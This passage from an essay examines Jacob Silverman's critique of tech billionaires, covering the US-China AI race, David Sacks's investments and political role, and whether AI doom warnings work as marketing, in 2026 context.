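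He would probably make such a statement whether or not it was true. Suppose an executive would predict strong demand 95 percent of the time when demand is coming and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. A listener who thought the chances were even should then raise his estimate only to about 51 percent. The prediction is nearly worthless as evidence, but it is no reason to expect weak demand. To judge demand, the listener has to look at something the executive does not control, such as what customers pay.

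That check gives Brockman some support, since Anthropic's paying subscribers were running into usage limits six months later. His conclusion that the spending would pay for itself is weaker, and readers can see why without knowing how much OpenAI stock he owns. American Affairs cites forecasts that OpenAI would spend about $1.50 in 2026 for each dollar of revenue. If the company multiplied both by ten, it would also multiply its losses by ten. To break even, it would need revenue to grow faster than costs, but Brockman's remark suggests that revenue would grow slightly more slowly than computing power.

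People are more believable when they say something that hurts their own business. Mashinsky and Bankman-Fried had nothing obvious to gain from telling McKenzie how little real money was in crypto. Critics have interests too. McKenzie had bet on a crypto crash, and Silverman sells books about the billionaires he criticizes, so their numbers also need checking.

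## AI claims in politics, and Silverman's place among the critics

Silverman thinks governments can overpay for AI just as investors can, and his example is the "AI race" with China. Shortly before *Gilded Rage* came out, Embedded asked him whether TikTok was a national security threat under Chinese ownership. Silverman thought it might be an espionage threat, but said Americans would be no better off if TikTok went to Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, or "some other US surveillance monster". He wanted the national security "obsession" to end, along with the chip war and the "completely undefined" AI race, which he said helps subsidize "some of the worst people in tech".

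He pointed out that China already matches or beats the United States in solar power, batteries, electric cars and certain chips, and he thought both countries gained from their close economic ties. He accepted that economic espionage is real and that governments should limit it, but he was not very concerned about Chinese companies getting more of Nvidia's chips.

### What the race is for

The word "undefined" is useful in that answer because a country could win an AI race by building superintelligence first, selling the most AI services abroad, making the best chips or putting AI to work in its armed forces. These goals can require opposite policies. The United States should keep its best chips away from Chinese companies if it wants to reach superintelligence first, but sell them as many as it can if it wants the world to depend on American technology. Politicians, and companies that want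 subsidies, can defend either policy with the same slogan if they never explain which race they mean.

*A Radicalized Right-Wing Silicon Valley Is Shaping Trump's AI Policies* (Goodman, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's September 2026 speech to the United Nations, in which he said that "whoever wins superintelligent, wins" and that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could give up some of its lead to be more cautious and still win, so the race alone does not justify rejecting all restraint. Trump has also called warnings about AI a hoax. That is hard to reconcile with the speech, because a technology that lets its owner defeat everyone else would be very dangerous if the owner lost control of it.

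Silverman's complaint about who gets the money does not settle whether the competition matters. Germany was a threat around 1940 even though American aircraft makers profited from rearmament. There are signs of a real contest over chips. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro had pleaded not guilty to charges of illegally diverting Nvidia-powered servers to China. Two Republicans in Congress had introduced a bill to ban exports to China of a type of machine that prints circuits onto chips. The charges are unproven, but such smuggling would only make sense if buyers in China badly wanted the hardware.

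Silverman's indifference to chip sales is the weakest part of his answer. China's success with batteries and electric cars shows that it is a capable competitor, which is a reason to take the contest more seriously. An AI model that excels at finding security flaws would help a hostile government break into hospitals or power companies whether or not Ellison made money from the American response. Silverman stressed the danger of war in that interview, so he may think that hostility makes war more likely and that export limits will fail anyway, but he did not spell this out.

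His argument about the subsidies is stronger. Even though China is a real rival, a particular tax break, contract or exemption from regulation may not help the United States compete with it. A company that wants such a favor still has to explain how it would help, which requires first saying what the two countries are competing to achieve.

### David Sacks

David Sacks is an investor, a former PayPal executive and a host of the *All-In* podcast. Silverman told Krugman that Sacks probably inspired *Gilded Rage*. Silverman's interest began with San Francisco politics, years before Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and crypto. Sacks helped pay for the recall of several school board members and then of the city's reformist district attorney, Chesa Boudin. He also joined a failed attempt to remove California's governor. After Boudin's recall, Sacks and others said publicly that they wanted to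 repeat the method elsewhere in the country.

Silverman thought the campaign relied on a caricature of San Francisco. He told WhoWhatWhy that violent crime had fallen under Boudin, but granted that break-ins and other property crime were a real problem. He had already profiled Sacks for The New Republic as "Silicon Valley's Prophet of Urban Doom". The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* calls the profile "a formative read".

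In late 2025, the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's finances. AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'* quotes its main finding, that he had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help "directly or indirectly". The Times also reported that he had pushed to remove government obstacles for AI companies, which put firms like Nvidia in line for as much as $200 billion in new sales. Some of his recommendations had gone against national security advice and alarmed White House colleagues. KQED's *How Trump's AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets* summarized the investigation as showing that he had influenced federal policy to benefit himself and his friends.

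Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules for temporary government employees and that the job had cost him money.

The number of stakes is less damning than it looks. An adviser with 449 stakes of $10,000 each would have $4.49 million at risk, while one with a single $50 million stake would have much more to gain. By 2025, so many startups had some tie to AI that almost any active technology investor would have held many such stakes. A policy that could help a company also may not have done so, or may have been a good policy anyway.

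An official with investments is a more serious problem than an executive who talks up his own company, because citizens have to live with a federal policy whether or not they trust the person behind it. Outsiders can't know an official's motives, so conflict-of-interest rules require him to sell the asset, stay out of the decision or obtain a waiver, and nobody has to prove that he was thinking of his own money. Silverman's question about who profits is therefore more useful for judging federal policy than for judging a sales forecast, though it still can't show that a policy is wrong.

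The Times's finding that Sacks overrode security officials would be a weak criticism coming from Silverman, who told Embedded that the national security "obsession" should go. A China hawk could object to the policy itself, but Silverman can more consistently object that Sacks and his friends stood to gain from decisions Sacks helped to make. Some of Trump's supporters also dislike the arrangement, including his former chief strategist Steve Bannon, whom AlterNet describes as one of Sacks's outspoken critics.

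Sacks gave up the adviser's post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. By then he had also endorsed a new political group, Innovation Council Action, which Transformer reported planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. Silverman had anticipated something like this in 2025, when he told WhoWhatWhy that the AI industry was modeling a new super PAC on the one that had made crypto so powerful in 2024. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections. Silverman expected crypto's most lasting influence to be on how technology companies do politics.

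### The September 2026 interview

Silverman discussed Sacks again on September 24, 2026, on the news program Democracy Now!, during a dispute over how dangerous AI had become. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month with his warning about human extinction, and Trump responded on social media that such fears were a hoax. According to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026), Trump also said he would not allow AI development to slow down. A day before the interview, Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as an unlikely marriage of convenience that had proved remarkably durable.

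Silverman's explanation was as much emotional as financial. He said that many technology billionaires are angry about "woke culture" and left-wing politics, and about any limits on what they can do, including with AI. He had given Krugman a fuller explanation the year before, saying that these men feel unappreciated by the public and think democracy and government have held up the future they wanted to build. He admitted that they had some real disputes with the Biden administration, such as a proposed tax on investment gains that owners had not yet cashed in. But technology companies did well in those years, and he concluded that their leaders mostly disliked challenges to their power.

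Anger is a plausible motive for Elon Musk, who has been open about his, but it explains less about executives who simply adapt to whoever is in office. Silverman's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who he says asked Trump what figure to give for Meta's spending on data infrastructure. Walker, who admired *Gilded Rage* while noting its left-liberal outlook, thought that many of the billionaires supported Trump out of fear or greed, and that their financial interests often clashed with his economic policies. Silverman would probably reply that the difference in motive matters little in practice, since he told WhoWhatWhy that believers and opportunists often end up doing the same things.

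Silverman expects some of the industry's largest companies to switch political sides opportunistically when the government changes. He also thinks that part of the industry has changed permanently and now behaves politically more like tobacco or oil companies.

In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them. This gave some support to both views. Mike Masnick pointed out in Techdirt that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful AI models were now cheering as Trump did it. That fits Silverman's suspicion that the investors' stated principles were mostly about power. The restrictions also show that AI companies do not fully control the government, since one of the industry's leaders lost the use of its best products.

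His account fits the leaders of the AI companies less well than it fits Sacks and Musk. The day before the interview, several AI chief executives addressed world leaders at the United Nations and called for some kind of international regulation. People who only want "free rein" would be unlikely to ask for rules. Many critics of the industry answer that the warnings and the requests for regulation are a way to gain power or sell products.

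### Are warnings of doom a form of marketing?

In April 2026 OpenAI published an "industrial policy" plan for the arrival of superintelligence. It proposed higher taxes on companies and capital gains, a public wealth fund, a four-day week and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (2026) treats the plan as a sales pitch. It mainly argues that talk of superintelligence and hacking machines works as "bizarro marketing" for companies that face growing public opposition, whether or not their executives believe it.

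A warning that a product could destroy civilization implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Investors may then pay more for a share of it, and customers may worry about being left behind. Politicians may decide that superintelligence is coming whatever they do, so they should work with the people who build it. In its plan, OpenAI also asked for public-private partnerships to expand the energy supply for AI, and for a "Right to AI" that would make basic access cheap or free. The New Republic noted that this right would also help OpenAI find more paying subscribers.

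An earlier version of the argument, published in Fortune (2024), held that talk of doom makes AI sound smarter than it is and pushes up stock prices. The essay added that such talk distracts governments from harms that are already happening, such as misinformation and scams with cloned voices, which the companies would rather leave the public to bear. Silverman is a contributing editor at The New Republic, but he did not argue in his long interviews with Krugman or WhoWhatWhy that companies warn of doom in order to sell AI. His one-line denial of an apocalyptic risk does not mention motives.

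The argument is strongest for warnings that don't cost a company sales. A chief executive who says on stage that his product is frighteningly powerful, then keeps selling it, gets attention without losing revenue. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model widely is harder to interpret. The company said Mythos was too good at finding serious security flaws, and it gave up sales by holding the model back. But it also won enormous publicity and supplied the model to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, among others. Masnick thought the truth probably lay somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and proper caution.

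The export controls in June were bad for business. They came after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A company that describes its product as a dangerous weapon makes it easier for a government to regulate it as one, though Anthropic's warnings did not cause the controls by themselves. The warnings were a risky strategy if Anthropic wanted only to sell more of its product.

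Some warnings about AI were not meant for customers, which makes them unlikely to be advertising. The New Republic itself mentions an internal email in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told other leaders of the company that it was losing sight of its mission to prevent an AGI "dictatorship". The fear is also older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

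The marketing argument fits Coxon's case least well. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reported that he told Axios he would not profit if his statements raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested. He did become famous overnight, which may have been a reward. But Merchant reported that several current employees publicly said they were worried too, and any who own shares could lose money if such warnings slowed their companies down. Marketing therefore cannot explain all of these warnings, although sincere people can still be mistaken.

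By September 2026, Sacks was one of the most influential people making this kind of argument. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Critics on the left were thus using much the same argument as a Trump adviser who, the Times had found, held hundreds of AI investments. Such an investor may profit if the public stops worrying and the government leaves AI alone. Anyone who rejects a claim because the person making it might gain from it would have to reject the claims of both Coxon's employers and Sacks, and would still not know whether advanced AI is dangerous.

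Stoller (2026) makes a better version of the argument in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, because his version does not require anyone to be lying. He thinks the more immediate danger is that the people who build AI will decide how society governs it. An executive can sincerely fear superintelligence and still prefer regulations that his company can afford and its smaller competitors cannot. His argument is close to Silverman's concerns, and readers can test it by checking which companies could comply with the proposed rules.

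### Where Silverman stands among the critics

Silverman is easy to confuse with other critics because they appear on the same podcasts and attack the same companies. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, focuses on company finances and argues that AI companies spend far more than their products can earn. Silverman made much the same argument in 2025 but set no date for a crash. The Argument and the programmer Dan Luu have both criticized Zitron's record as a forecaster, but Zitron's wrong predictions should not count against Silverman, who made few forecasts of that kind.

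Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, regards AGI as a fantasy. In the episode *The Gilded Rage of Tech Billionaires*, Marx interviewed Silverman about how Silicon Valley's leaders use their influence, a subject on which the two broadly agree. Silverman has been more guarded about AGI. He has mocked the industry for taking its arrival for granted, but he has not said that it is impossible to build.

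Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues on technical grounds that language models lack the reliable reasoning and understanding of the world that general intelligence needs. Both he and Silverman object to chatbots confidently making things up, but Silverman reported on a product that failed him and has no comparable theory about what language models can never do. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore a bigger problem for Marcus's position than for Silverman's.

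Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* compares AI companies to empires. The Nerd Reich's *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power* describes the book's accounts of Kenyan workers who moderated traumatic content for poverty wages, and of communities from Chile to Arizona that are defending their local resources. Hao and Silverman agree that a few companies have too much power. Her reporting focuses more on the people the industry harms, while his focuses on the owners, their investors and their political donations. His work is therefore more useful for understanding Sacks than for understanding working conditions in Nairobi, about which he has written little.

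Silverman also partly agrees with critics who blame weak government. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that the press's fascination with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, which is that the regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. Silverman has praised Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission, as probably the Biden administration's most effective appointee. He thought her ideas about competition could have helped most of the technology industry, though probably not its most powerful companies. But stronger regulators would also help people who fear extinction, since someone would have to inspect the most advanced models and stop the release of any that proved unsafe.
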